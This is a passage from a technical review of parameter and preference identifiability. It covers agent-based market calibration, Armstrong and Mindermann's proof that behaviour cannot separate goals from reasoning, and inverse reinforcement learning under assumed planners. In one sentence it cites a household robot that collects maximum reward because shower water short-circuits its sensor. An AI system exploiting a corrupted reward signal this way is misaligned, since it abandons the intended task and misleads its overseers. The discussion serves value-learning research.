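Stillman and colleagues report that they could identify the six parameters with a root-mean-square error of 0.77, but they don't give the scale of this error. Their posteriors are more informative than this figure. In tests on simulated data, the posteriors for κ and σ were narrow. Stillman and colleagues also report that uncertainty was low for the two values of m, but that the parameters of the momentum traders typically remained as uncertain as under the prior.

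The formula suggests why. When s × trend is large, tanh is close to 1 or −1, so m can be inferred from the demand, but s hardly affects it. When s × trend is small, the demand is roughly m × s × trend, so only the product of m and s can be inferred, just as only βd could be inferred from the softmax choices. Only trends of intermediate size can be used to separate the two parameters. The price equation also contains an exact equivalence, since doubling the effect of demand on the price and halving κ, σ and both values of m would leave every price unchanged. Stillman and colleagues avoided this problem by not estimating the effect of demand.

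They also calibrated a zero-intelligence model. Its market-order rate stayed uncertain across the prior's whole range, and with one type of data the rate's posterior had two peaks. Their data included the volume waiting at the best prices, recorded every second, so neither one-minute prices nor a crude search can explain this result. But the data did not include traded volume, the feature that made this rate easy to recover in the Preis model.

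A posterior can also be too narrow or too wide. Simulation-based calibration, which *Black-box Bayesian inference for economic agent-based models* (2022) applies to another model of traders, checks for this by comparing known parameters with draws from their estimated posteriors. If the posteriors are well calibrated, the true value should be equally likely to fall at any rank among the draws. A method that always returned the prior would also pass, so the test does not measure how much information the method extracts from the data.

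Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026) combine a neural posterior with a further search in *Calibrating Agent-Based Financial Markets Simulators with Pretrainable Automatic Posterior Transformation-Based Surrogates*. They compared their method with three others on ten synthetic datasets from the Preis model and measured the distance between the estimated and true parameters. On one dataset, a good fit to the data was a poor guide to the parameters. All four methods matched the data almost equally well, with average misfits within about 1.5% of one another, but the parameter error was 0.30 for the new method and between 0.81 and 1.09 for the others, on a scale where each parameter's range has length 1.

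Across the ten datasets, the new method's parameter error averaged 0.48, about half that of the three older methods, which averaged between 0.90 and 0.97. However, Jiang and colleagues had to relax their standard of success for this model, and counted any error up to 0.73 as a success. Guessing the middle of every range would have given an average error of 0.70 and met that standard on five of the ten datasets. The older methods did worse than this guess. The new method did better on average, which suggests that the data contain some usable information about the parameters, but its estimates were still far from exact, and on two datasets the guess was closer to the truth.

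### Recovery in a simulation and recovery from a market

Most of these successes concern simulated data. Platt defends such tests on the grounds that every economic model is wrong to some extent, so a poor fit to real data may be due to the model rather than the calibration method. But a successful test shows only recoverability, meaning that the method can find a model's parameters from data that model produced. For empirical identification, the real data must also determine the parameter's value, and the model must be close enough to the real market for that value to describe real traders. If no group of traders responds to mispricing in the way the extended Chiarella model assumes, a precise estimate of κ describes the prices in the model's terms but doesn't measure anyone's behaviour.

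*Testing, not presuming, adequacy* gives an example from a resale market for luxury goods rather than a stock exchange. It divided about 42,000 buyers into four groups and simulated which brands each group would buy. Its method recovered the parameters from simulated data in all four groups, although less well for the one that controls how much buyers of the same type differ. Increasing the number of training simulations from 1,500 to 8,000 did not make that parameter's posterior more reliable. In every group, the real purchases fell outside the range that the simulator could normally produce, by a factor of 1.6 to 1.8. Adding a parameter to correct the most obvious mismatch reduced the factor to between 1.1 and 1.5, which still left every group outside the range.

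Stillman and colleagues also studied a real trading day on the Hong Kong exchange. The posteriors were again narrow for the parameters of the fundamental and noise traders and mostly wide for those of the momentum traders. The calibrated simulation reproduced several features of the day, but it produced a negative relation between returns and volatility that the real data lacked. Stillman and colleagues acknowledge that their posterior is correct only if the model can describe the process that produced the data and the prior is suitable.

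The matching-engine model from Gebbie's group shows how hard it is to get past this stage. Jericevich and colleagues expected some of its parameters to compensate for one another, so they fixed several in advance, which provides no evidence about the values of those parameters. The fixed parameters included those for how often traders place orders and how long orders wait before cancellation, the same kinds of behaviour that Platt and Gebbie had failed to recover.

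Jericevich and colleagues calibrated the remaining five parameters to an hour of trading in Naspers, a company listed in Johannesburg. They estimated the ratio of liquidity providers to liquidity takers at 6.0, with a 95% interval from 3.6 to 8.4, and how much traders disagree about the share's value at 0.42, with an interval from 0.08 to 0.76. The fit was also poor in several respects. For example, the kurtosis was about 2,300 in the simulation and 4 in the real data. They accept that such a model usually has no unique set of parameters, and that without one, nobody can argue that a change in the model reflects the same change in the market.

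A close fit to real data would not show that the parameters had been recovered either. The simulator in *EvoMarket* (Zhong, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares its order book with the real one at regular checkpoints and adds orders to close the gap. It can reproduce an hour of Chinese trading in about 12 seconds, with a typical price error below 0.1 yuan. A conventional search left an error about ten times as large and took about 300 times as long. This is a considerable advance for someone who needs a realistic market in which to test a new rule. But the added orders help to produce the match, so the match is not evidence that the other simulated traders behave like real ones.

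Better data and methods have therefore weakened the claim that traders' behaviour cannot be inferred from prices and order books. They have revealed less about incentives, because the parameters that Wang, Stillman, Jiang and their colleagues estimated describe how traders place orders, form forecasts or respond to prices, not what they gain by doing so. Even a record of every order, with each trader's name attached, would not show whether a trader had a mild preference and acted on it precisely or had a strong one and acted on it carelessly.

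## The argument that behaviour cannot separate goals from reasoning

Even a record of every order would cover only what traders happened to do. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider an observer who knows what a person would do in every possible situation and how the world would respond, so more watching would add nothing. They prove that this observer still can't work out what the person wants without assuming something about how the person reasons.

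### Any reward fits some planner

In Armstrong and Mindermann's setting, the person's policy π always gives the same action in a given state, and the rewards in a reward function R lie between −1 and 1. The planner p can follow any rule, however irrational, so it contains all of the person's skill, biases and mistakes. A pair (p, R) is compatible with the policy if

p(R) = π.

The observer has to pick out the pair that describes the person from all the compatible ones.

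Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function R, some planner p satisfies p(R) = π. To prove it, let p be the planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives. Then p(R) = π, so the pair (p, R) is compatible with π. Since this holds for every R, the observer can't rule out any reward function.

This ambiguity is wider than in the example of the agent that picks A 88% of the time. There, the observer assumed the softmax rule, which left a curve of possible values but ruled out indifference between A and B. Without an assumed planner, the identified set contains every reward function, including one that is zero everywhere.

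Compatible pairs of goals and reasoning are exactly equivalent, so more data about the person's behaviour cannot separate them. The simulated markets posed a different problem, which looked more like weak identification.

Some ambiguity would remain even if the planner were known. An observer who knows that an agent follows the softmax rule can recover its reward function only up to a state-dependent potential, as *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains. Armstrong and Mindermann's result concerns the further ambiguity from not knowing how rational the agent is.

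The same point appears in the formula for how well a reward function explains the policy:

P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) P(p), summed over all planners p.

Without P(p), the observer's prior over planners, the left-hand side is undefined. Armstrong and Mindermann treat this as an instance of David Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without an extra assumption.

### Three degenerate explanations

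Suppose a man buys biscuits whenever he goes to the shop and throws them away when he gets home. He could walk past them at the shop or eat them at home. Most people would guess that he wants to eat less sugar, gives in to temptation at the shop and regains his resolve at home.

Armstrong and Mindermann describe three other pairs, which they call degenerate, that fit this policy, or any policy, by copying it. The indifferent planner always returns the man's policy and is paired with a reward function of zero. The greedy planner takes whichever action has the highest immediate reward and is paired with R_π, which gives 1 to whatever the man does and 0 to everything else. The anti-greedy planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward and is paired with −R_π.

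| State and action | Reward with the indifferent planner | Reward with the greedy planner | Reward with the anti-greedy planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop: buy biscuits | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Shop: walk past | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Home: throw them away | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Home: eat them | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At the shop, the greedy planner compares 1 with 0 and buys. The anti-greedy planner compares −1 with 0 and also buys, because −1 is lower. The indifferent planner buys without comparing anything. All three throw the biscuits away at home.

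The pairs make identical predictions, but a machine trying to help the man would act differently depending on which one it accepted. If it thought he was fighting temptation, it might suggest a shop that sells no biscuits. If it accepted the greedy pair, it would deliver biscuits and make sure the bin had room for him to throw them away. With the anti-greedy pair, it would stop him from buying biscuits and from throwing away any he already had. With the indifferent pair, it would conclude that nothing it did mattered to him.

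### The cost of not knowing the reward

A machine might try to hedge by choosing a policy that does reasonably well under every reward function. Its regret measures how far it falls short:

Reg(ρ, R) = V*(R) − V(ρ, R),

where V(ρ, R) is the total reward that the machine's policy ρ can expect under R, and V*(R) is the most that any policy could expect. Armstrong and Mindermann take a limit on such hedging from Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*. That work deals with agents whose reward signal may be wrong, such as a household robot that receives the maximum reward in the shower because water short-circuits its sensor. The limit is

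max over R of Reg(ρ, R) ≥ ½ × [max over ρ′ and R of Reg(ρ′, R)].

Whatever the machine does, its regret under some reward function is at least half the worst regret that any policy could have.

The proof works by reversing the rewards. Let R be the reward function with the largest gap between the best possible total, M, and the worst, m. If the machine's policy earns a total of G under R, its regret is M − G. Under −R every total changes sign, so the best possible total is −m, the machine earns −G, and its regret is G − m. The two regrets add up to M − m, the largest regret possible, so at least one of them must be half of that or more.

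For example, suppose a machine decides each day for ten days whether to stock biscuits. A day with biscuits is worth either 1 or −1 to the man, and a day without them is worth the opposite. Stocking them every day gives a total of 10 or −10. The best possible total is 10 in both cases, so the regret is either 0 or 20. Stocking them on five days gives a total of 0 and a regret of 10 in both cases, which is half the worst regret. Similarly, in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), an agent that doesn't know which of two states is valuable can do no better than alternate between them, and loses half of what it could have gained.

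This is a worst-case bound, and it comes only from not knowing the reward function. A referee for the machine-learning conference NIPS (2018) pointed out that Everitt and colleagues had already proved it, with a corrupted signal in place of the planner. The referee considered the simplicity argument the paper's main new contribution.

### Why a preference for simplicity does not help

The degenerate pairs look contrived, and scientists usually reject contrived hypotheses in favour of simpler ones, a principle called Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that prints a description of an object. A million nines have low complexity because a short loop can print them, whereas a program that prints a million random digits has to be long enough to contain more or less all of them.

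This length depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the single character 0 stands for the man's true planner and reward, and every other pair takes a billion characters. To exclude such tricks, Armstrong and Mindermann require a "reasonable" language, in which a few basic operations are short to write, including applying a planner to a reward function, reversing the sign of both, and turning a policy into the indifferent planner or into R_π. A language is c-reasonable if converting any pair into a degenerate pair, or into its sign-reversed version, adds at most c bits to the shortest program.

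The proof then has three steps. Start with the shortest program for any compatible pair (p, R). Apply p to R to obtain the policy π. Then build one of the degenerate pairs from π. These extra instructions are the same however complicated the person is, so

K(degenerate pair) ≤ K(simplest compatible pair) + c,

where K is the complexity. If the simplest compatible pair takes a billion bits and c is 1,000, each degenerate pair takes at most a billion and a thousand.

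The true pair also has a sign-reversed version, (−p, −R), where −p is the planner that reverses any reward function it receives and then acts as p would. Since −p reverses −R back to R, both pairs produce the same policy. Reversing the signs again restores the original pair, so the complexities of the two pairs differ by at most c. An observer who prefers simpler explanations therefore has little reason to choose what the man wants over its opposite.

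The same behaviour can sometimes fit both a reward function and its negative without assuming a perverse planner. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker hand in which Alice holds a full house and can lose only if Bob has the two remaining tens. Bob plays very confidently, and Alice calls his bet. She may want his money and have calculated that he probably doesn't hold the tens. Or she may be attracted to him, want to flatter him by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that he does hold them. Her reward functions in the two cases are negatives of each other, but she acts sensibly in both, given what she believes about his cards.

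Mistaken beliefs create a similar ambiguity for people who learn by trial and error. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) compares a biased user with an unbiased user in a different environment. For example, a slot machine might pay out 80% of the time, but a player who overlooks a quarter of the wins remembers a rate of 60%. An attentive player at a machine that pays out 60% of the time remembers the same rate. If both players use the same learning rule, their choices follow the same distribution, so an observer who sees only the choices can't tell which player is biased. Unlike Armstrong and Mindermann's observer, this one doesn't know how often the machines pay out.

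### What is proved and what is conjectured

Armstrong and Mindermann have proved that the degenerate pairs are nearly as simple as any compatible pair, and that reversing the signs adds little complexity, but not that the degenerate pairs are simpler than the true one. If the shortest way to generate the man's behaviour used his actual desires and weaknesses, the true pair would be the simplest and the degenerate pairs slightly more complex. Occam's razor would then favour the true pair, perhaps by a wide margin. Under the usual simplicity prior, each additional bit halves a pair's probability, so a difference of only ten bits gives odds of about 1,000 to 1.

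The size of c therefore matters, and nobody has calculated it. The NIPS referee objected that c could be large, in which case a very large number of pairs might be among the simplest. The referee also found too little support for the assumption that the true pair is complex. The later version of the paper presents this assumption as a conjecture and gives three arguments for it.

One argument is based on how detailed human biases are. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A true planner and reward would have to account for such differences, because together they determine how much a person loses through bias in every state. For the degenerate pairs, this loss is constant, at zero per step for the indifferent and greedy pairs and one unit per step for the anti-greedy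 pair.

Another argument is that people judge rationality differently, so dividing behaviour into goals and mistakes requires choices that the behaviour doesn't settle. The psychologist Joan Miller found that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky found that people disagreed about which choice was rational in a well-known puzzle about gambles, and that some changed their minds after hearing an argument. The last argument is that philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple way to derive goals from behaviour without finding one.

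These arguments make it plausible that the true pair is complex, but the conjecture requires it to be more complex than the shortest program for the policy, which is itself enormous. Parallel arguments would apply to physics. One could "explain" the history of the universe with initial conditions that list every event and a law that does nothing. Physicists have not finished finding the true laws either, but few people conclude that simplicity is no guide to those laws. However, physicists can often settle for a theory that predicts well, regardless of how it divides laws from initial conditions. An observer who wants to help someone needs the right division between goals and mistakes, which predictive accuracy cannot identify because all the compatible pairs predict equally well.

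Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't obviously help. Counting running time as well as length doesn't penalise the indifferent pair, which takes no longer to run than the policy itself. Requiring only the reward function to be simple favours the indifferent pair, whose reward is zero, and requiring only the planner to be simple favours the greedy pair. Requiring the planner and reward function to be equally complex excludes all three degenerate pairs, but an observer could still explain behaviour in some states with the indifferent pair and in the rest with the greedy pair. But Rohin Shah, who introduced a reposted version of Armstrong's *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…*, notes that the proof is specific to Kolmogorov complexity and doesn't clearly extend to every method that machine-learning researchers use to favour simple models, though he regards it as suggestive.

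### Priors that favour sensible planners

If simplicity is not enough, the observer could start from a prior that favours competent planners. A reader of Armstrong's post *Reward learning summary*, which outlines the problem, proposed scoring each planner by the average reward it would earn on randomly chosen reward functions. On this view, evolution is more likely to produce planners with high scores.

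In the biscuit example, if each of the four rewards is drawn uniformly from between −1 and 1, the greedy planner averages a reward of 1/3 per step, the indifferent planner 0 and the anti-greedy planner −1/3. The prior therefore gives less weight to two of the three degenerate pairs. But it favours the greedy one, and where planning ahead increases reward, it favours a perfectly rational planner even more. An observer who used this prior would tend to treat the man's lapses at the shop as something he wanted.

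A reader of Armstrong's other post argued that ordinary observations and a few obvious constraints would be enough. Someone who picks up a knife and makes a sandwich, instead of stabbing himself, presumably didn't want to be stabbed. Armstrong agreed that any particular absurd reward function is easy to reject. But he replied that many others would remain, many of them simpler than the true one, and that adding enough constraints to exclude them all would amount to specifying the true reward by hand. The reader still doubted that the constraints had to be so elaborate. The theorem shows that some constraints are necessary, but the exchange doesn't settle how many, because neither of them had a worked-out set to test.

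### The assumptions people share

People routinely work out what others want, and they often agree with one another. Armstrong and Mindermann use this agreement to identify what an observer needs besides behaviour. The theorem applies to human observers too, so people who agree about a stranger's motives must share beliefs that go beyond a preference for simplicity and that they didn't learn from observation alone. These beliefs, which Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, cover which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. In the biscuit example, most people assume that nobody values throwing food away for its own sake and that temptation is stronger in front of a shelf.

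Normative assumptions seem necessary even when the observer knows exactly how an agent works. Armstrong describes a machine whose complete program is to keep pressing one button until an outsider presses a switch, then keep pressing another button until the outsider presses the switch again. One could say that the machine likes the first button and the switch overrides its wishes, that it likes the second button and the switch frees it to press that one, or that the switch changes what it likes. The same question arises when a manipulative advertisement persuades someone to buy a product, because the purchase may satisfy a desire or the advertiser may have overridden one.

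In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026), Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues make a weaker assumption about the planner than full rationality. They suppose that each person who demonstrates a task falls short of the best possible performance by no more than a stated amount. Each new demonstrator can then rule out more reward functions. But no demonstration can rule out a reward that is the same for every action, because every policy is optimal under it. Kim and colleagues therefore need another rule for choosing among the remaining rewards.

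### Learning the planner from examples

Another approach is to learn the planner from cases in which the observer already knows the reward. Economists have done something similar with beliefs. Rawat and Rust point out that an observer can assume a tennis player who is serving wants to win the game, which makes it easier to infer what the player believes about each type of serve.

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested this approach on simulated agents moving around small grids with seven rewarding or punishing squares. Some agents were short-sighted, overconfident, too cautious or inconsistent about the future, and half of them also acted with random noise. Shah and colleagues assumed each kind of agent plans the same way on similar grids. They used a neural network as the planner so they could adjust it until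 it reproduced the agents' behaviour.

In one method, Shah and colleagues trained the network on 7,000 examples with known rewards and then used it to infer the rewards in 1,000 others. In another, which used no known rewards, they first trained the network to imitate an optimal agent and then adjusted both the network and the inferred rewards to fit the observed behaviour. They scored each method by letting a perfect planner act on the inferred rewards and measuring how much of the available true reward it collected.

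| Method | Average score over twelve kinds of agent |
|---|---|
| Network trained to assume an optimal agent | 67% |
| Network trained to assume a noisily rational agent | 80% |
| Planner learned from known rewards | 90% |
| Planner and rewards learned together, starting near optimal (two versions) | 85% and 86% |
| Planner and rewards learned together, without that start (two versions) | −4% and 3% |
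| Exact planning formula for a near-optimal agent | 72% |

The theorem would lead one to expect these scores near zero, because nothing directs the method towards the true pair without known rewards or a near-optimal starting point. One of these two versions nevertheless best predicted what optimal agents would do on grids with different walls. It predicted 72% of their actions, compared with 60% to 64% for the other networks, but this accuracy was not evidence that it had found the right reward.

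Shah and colleagues called their findings mixed. When the agent was optimal, the exact formula scored 98% and the learned planners about 87%, so they concluded that the neural network's errors outweighed the benefit of learning a bias. But the exact formula's average was well below those of the learned planners, because it scored only 9% on two of the noisy kinds of agent. An exact planner is better when the assumption behind it is nearly right, but can be much worse when it isn't.

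Later work removed most of the technical difficulty. In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) skip the planner and train a network to infer rewards directly from behaviour. On Shah and colleagues' grids, this method came close to the maximum score for every kind of agent. In a simulated task where a robot arm had to pick up and place an object, the demonstrator reached towards the goal without picking anything up. A robot trained on the rewards inferred from these gestures covered 82% of the distance to the goal on average, compared with 90% for a robot trained on the true reward. Three methods that imitate the demonstrator made no progress.

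Even systematically wrong behaviour can reveal a goal in this way. In another task, some demonstrators always reached for a point away from the goal, in some cases its mirror image. The network could learn the rule and reverse it, as long as different goals led to different movements. Bias can make a goal easier to infer once the observer understands it. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person avoids a dangerous hole whatever rewards lie beyond it, while an optimist takes the risk and so reveals which reward is larger.

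This is consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann's argument, because the examples with known rewards supply the information that behaviour lacks. Schwarzer and colleagues also need the new behaviour to come from the same distribution as the examples. In their robot experiments, the simulator provided 10,000 true rewards for each of 1,280 tasks. For the man with the biscuits, someone would have to decide what he and people like him really wanted in enough other cases to train the network, and those decisions would rest on normative assumptions.

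## The view that assumed rationality narrows the rewards to a known set

Many IRL theorists, and many economists who study individual choices, accept that behaviour alone can't reveal both the planner and the reward. They therefore assume a planner, usually a rational or nearly rational one, and work out exactly which reward functions fit the policy. In their view, an observer can narrow this set with further assumptions or, for some purposes, ignore the remaining ambiguity.

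Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell took this approach in 2000, in the paper that introduced IRL. They assumed that the agent acts optimally and that its reward depends only on its current state, and they described every reward function that fits the agent's behaviour. To choose one, they looked for the reward under which the agent's policy outperforms the alternatives by the widest margin. Rawat and Rust report a later finding by Ramachandran and Amir that this rule is equivalent to a prior belief that most states carry no reward. Choosing a single reward therefore required an assumption about the agent's goals as well as the one about its planner. More recent work often studies the whole set of rewards instead.

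### Rewards that fit the same policy

Suppose a student decides whether to enrol on a course and then whether to finish it or drop out. Her discount factor γ is 0.9, so each step of delay reduces the value of a reward by a tenth. Here are two reward functions she might have.

| Action | First reward function | Second reward function |
|---|---|---|
| Stay away | 0 | 0 |
| Enrol | 0 | 9 |
| Finish | 10 | 0 |
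| Drop out | 0 | −10 |

Under the first reward, the student wants the qualification, while under the second she enjoys enrolling and dreads dropping out. Enrolling and finishing is worth 9 under both rewards (0.9 × 10 under the first and 9 + 0 under the second). Enrolling and dropping out is worth 0 under both (0 under the first and 9 − 0.9 × 10 under the second), so she makes the same choices with either reward.

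The two functions differ by potential shaping, which Ng, Russell and Daishi Harada described in 1999. It gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from s to s′. In the example, being enrolled has a potential of 10 and every other state has a potential of 0. Entering the enrolled state adds 0.9 × 10 = 9, and leaving it subtracts 10. She leaves one step later, so the 10 counts as 9 and the two changes cancel. If she stays enrolled for extra steps, each one adds 9 − 10 = −1, and the discounted sum is still zero.

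Over any path, the added amounts come to

Σ γᵗ [γΦ(s_{t+1}) − Φ(s_t)] = −Φ(s₀),

because every potential except the first appears twice, with opposite signs. The total depends only on where the agent starts, so it can't affect any choice.

Skalse and colleagues describe a second change to the rewards that doesn't affect behaviour, which they call S′-redistribution. It shifts reward between the possible outcomes of an action while keeping the average the same. If it rains on one ride in five, a cyclist who loses 1 on every ride has the same average reward as one who loses 5 when it rains and nothing when it's dry. An observer who knows only when each of them rides can't tell them apart. This ambiguity disappears if the observer assumes that rewards depend on the state and the action but not on what happens next.

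### What each planner leaves open

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) works out the remaining ambiguity for the three planners that IRL researchers most often assume. An optimal planner takes only the best actions. A Boltzmann-rational planner applies the softmax rule to the long-run value of each action, which it calculates as if all its later actions will be optimal. A maximum-causal-entropy planner maximises reward plus a bonus for entropy, a measure of how unpredictable its actions are. It therefore takes its own future randomness into account. For example, it may prefer a slow direct train to a faster route on which a missed connection would mean a long delay.

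| Assumed planner | Changes to the reward that leave the policy the same | What the policy reveals in the same environment |
|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann-rational, with known precision | Potential shaping and S′-redistribution | The ranking of all policies |
| Maximum causal entropy, with known entropy weight | Potential shaping and S′-redistribution | The ranking of all policies |
| Optimal, using every best action | Any change that keeps the same best actions in every state | The best policies, but rarely the ranking of the rest |

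The noisy planners reveal more because their mistakes carry information. A diner who always orders soup shows that soup is her favourite, but not whether she prefers fish to steak. If she instead follows the softmax rule and orders soup 70% of the time, fish 20% and steak 10%, an observer can infer that she prefers soup to fish and fish to steak, even without knowing her precision.

For either noisy planner, all reward functions in the identified set give the same ranking of all policies. Skalse and Abate therefore regard this ambiguity as harmless if the observer uses the inferred reward in the environment where the agent was observed, with the same discount factor. They can't guarantee this for new environments.

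### The same problem in economics

Economists call their version of this problem dynamic discrete choice. Rawat and Rust show that its standard model produces the same policies as the maximum-causal-entropy planner.

| Dynamic discrete choice | Inverse reinforcement learning |
|---|---|
| Utility | Reward |
| Conditional choice probabilities | Policy |
| Choice-specific value | Q-value, the long-run value of an action |
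| Unobserved preference shocks with scale σ | Entropy bonus with weight σ |
| Rational expectations | The agent plans with the true transition probabilities |

The choices don't determine the rewards because there are more rewards than independent choice probabilities. With ten states and three actions in each, there are 30 rewards to find, but the policy gives only 20 independent numbers, since the three probabilities in each state add up to one. The difference is ten, or one per state, which is exactly the number of free values in potential shaping.

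The missing numbers also appear in the formula that connects the rewards to the policy. For a maximum-causal-entropy planner,

r(s, a) = σ ln π(a | s) + V(s) − γ E[V(s′)],

where π(a | s) is the probability of taking action a in state s, V(s) is the long-run value of being in s, and E is the average over possible next states. The observer knows the policy but not V, and any choice of V gives a reward function that fits. Setting V to zero everywhere gives r = σ ln π(a | s), which rewards the agent for doing whatever it usually does and makes every state equally good. This resembles the greedy pair from the argument about unknown planners, but here it fits a planner that the observer has already accepted.

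Economists usually remove the ambiguity by assuming they know the payoff of one action in each state, the anchor action. In the example with ten states, applying the formula to the anchor actions gives ten equations for the ten unknown values of V. Solving them gives V, and the formula then gives all the other rewards.

The estimated rewards depend on the anchor, which is the outcome the economist assumes is worth 0. Suppose the student has σ = 5 and, once enrolled, finishes 88% of the time. The log-odds of finishing are 2, so finishing is worth 2σ = 10 more to her than dropping out. Her choices fit perfectly whether the economist sets dropping out at 0 and finishing at 10, or finishing at 0 and dropping out at −10.

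Some anchors are easier to defend than others. Rawat and Rust describe a study of readers of serialised fiction, in which Lee, Sudhir and Wang assumed that readers get nothing from a story after giving it up. That assumption seems reasonable for most readers, though perhaps not for someone who hates leaving a story unfinished.

Economists including Rust in 1994, and Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar in 2002, established that choices don't determine rewards without further restrictions. In the standard approach, the economist needs an anchor, but must also fix the discount factor and the distribution of the shocks, and know what the agent believes about the consequences of each action.

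A lower discount factor and larger delayed rewards can produce the same behaviour. Suppose a person is indifferent between doing nothing and giving up 9 units of reward now for a benefit one step later. As with βd earlier, the observer learns only a product, γ × benefit = 9, and can't distinguish a patient person (γ = 0.9) who values the benefit at 10 from an impatient one (γ = 0.5) who values it at 18. Rawat and Rust note that Abbring and Daljord identified the discount factor, but only by restricting the rewards and assuming that the agent's beliefs are correct.

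The distribution of the shocks matters most for one-sided choices. If someone picks A over B 99.9% of the time, the standard distribution implies that A is better by 3.8 standard deviations of the difference between the shocks. With a normal distribution, the same choices imply 3.1, so the inferred preference is almost a fifth weaker.

### Choosing within the set

A preference for simple rewards can be more useful once the observer has fixed the planner. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (Shehab, Tercan and Ozay, 2025) studies agents whose rewards may change over time. Changing rewards make the ambiguity worse, because the observer can choose a different V at every time step. To choose among the rewards that fit the behaviour, the paper proposes preferring either those that change as rarely as possible or those built from as few features as possible.

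For the first, their algorithm starts at the end of the task and works backwards. It finds the longest final period that a constant reward can explain, then does the same for the period before, and so on. Shehab and colleagues prove that this gives the smallest possible number of changes. The answer isn't always unique, because the algorithm may pick any constant reward that fits a period, and it reports the earliest possible changes when later ones might fit equally well. The proof also doesn't show that the agent's true reward changed so rarely. That is an assumption, which may be more plausible for a delivery driver's priorities over a day than for a child's over an afternoon.

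### When the assumed planner is wrong

The main objection to this approach is misspecification, because people aren't optimal and don't follow the softmax rule exactly. Skalse and Abate therefore ask which differences between the assumed planner and the true one are safe. Under their weaker standard, a difference is safe if the inferred reward has the same best policies as the true reward. Their stronger standard requires both rewards to rank all policies in the same order.

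An observer who assumes a Boltzmann-rational planner meets the weaker standard if the true planner takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often. Beyond that, the exact probabilities don't matter, so a planner that picks the best of four options 40% of the time and the others 20% each would qualify. The observer meets the stronger standard only if the true planner is also Boltzmann-rational, though the observer can be wrong about its precision. An observer who assumes maximum causal entropy can likewise be wrong about the weight on entropy and still meet the stronger standard, but Skalse and Abate prove that no other error is allowed.

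Assuming optimality leaves no room for error by either standard. The observer has to treat every action the agent takes as one of its best, and so interprets even a single mistake as a preference.

An observer who mistakes a maximum-causal-entropy planner for a Boltzmann-rational one can also infer the wrong rewards. Suppose a tourist chooses between two streets. The first has ten equally good cafés. The second has one café that is just as good and nine terrible ones, but the walk there is more pleasant by 1 unit of reward, so it is the better street for someone who chooses well. A maximum-causal-entropy planner with an entropy weight of 1 and a discount factor of 0.9 gets a bonus worth 0.9 × ln 10, or about 2.1, from being able to choose at random among ten good cafés, so it picks the first street about three-quarters of the time. An observer who assumes the planner is Boltzmann-rational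 will conclude that the first street is better.

Errors in the discount factor are more worrying, because even a tiny one removes the guarantee. A third reward function for the student uses a potential of 1,000 instead of 10. She gains 900 by enrolling, loses 990 by finishing and loses 1,000 by dropping out. With a discount factor of 0.9, enrolling and finishing is still worth 900 − 891 = 9, so she behaves as before.

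Suppose the observer assumes a discount factor of 0.91. The observer must infer the same reward for this student as for the one who wants the qualification, because they behave identically. But with that discount factor, enrolling and finishing is worth 9.1 to the student who wants the qualification and 900 − 900.9 = −0.9 to the other. The first should enrol and the other should not, so the observer is wrong about at least one of them.

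Skalse and Abate prove a general version of this result. They measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, when they rank all policies the same way, to 1, when they are opposites. If the agent's actions have any effect on what happens next, and the assumed discount factor differs at all from the true one, an error below 0.5 cannot be guaranteed for any of the three planners.

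The same holds for errors about the environment. Suppose a cyclist gains 100 on a dry ride and loses 405 on a wet one. If it rains on 20% of rides, the cyclist's average loss is 1, the same as someone who loses 1 on every ride. If it rained on 25%, the average loss would be about 26. Someone who misjudges the weather slightly could therefore be badly wrong about how much the cyclist dislikes riding.

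These are worst cases, and they depend on strange rewards, such as gaining 900 by enrolling on a course and losing 990 by finishing it. If no potential is larger than 10, changing the discount factor from 0.9 to 0.91 alters the effect of shaping by at most 0.1 per step. An anchor also limits the error, because it fixes the potentials. Suppose that, for the student with σ = 5 who wants the qualification, the observer correctly assumes that staying away and dropping out are both worth 0. With an assumed discount factor of 0.91, the observer still infers that finishing is worth 10, but that enrolling is worth −0.1 instead of 0. Even with an assumed factor of 0.8, the error for enrolling is only about 1.1. The economists' reference payoff can therefore limit the error from a wrong discount factor, although a wrong reference payoff causes errors too.

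Skalse and Abate also show that small errors in the observed policy can produce large errors in the reward. An agent that picks A 50.1% of the time slightly prefers A, but an observer who estimates 49.9% will infer the opposite preference. They acknowledge that their proof only establishes a problem for rewards very close to zero, which few agents are likely to have. They cite evidence from *Human irrationality* that making the assumed planner more accurate reduces the error in the inferred reward. The theorems rule out a general guarantee that the error will be small, but they don't show that it is typically large.

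### People who change their minds

The three standard planners all discount exponentially, so each further step of delay reduces a reward's weight by the same proportion. Many experiments suggest that hyperbolic discounting describes people better. It gives a reward after t steps a weight of 1/(1 + kt), where k is positive, so the first steps of delay matter most. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) illustrates the consequences with a gym membership.

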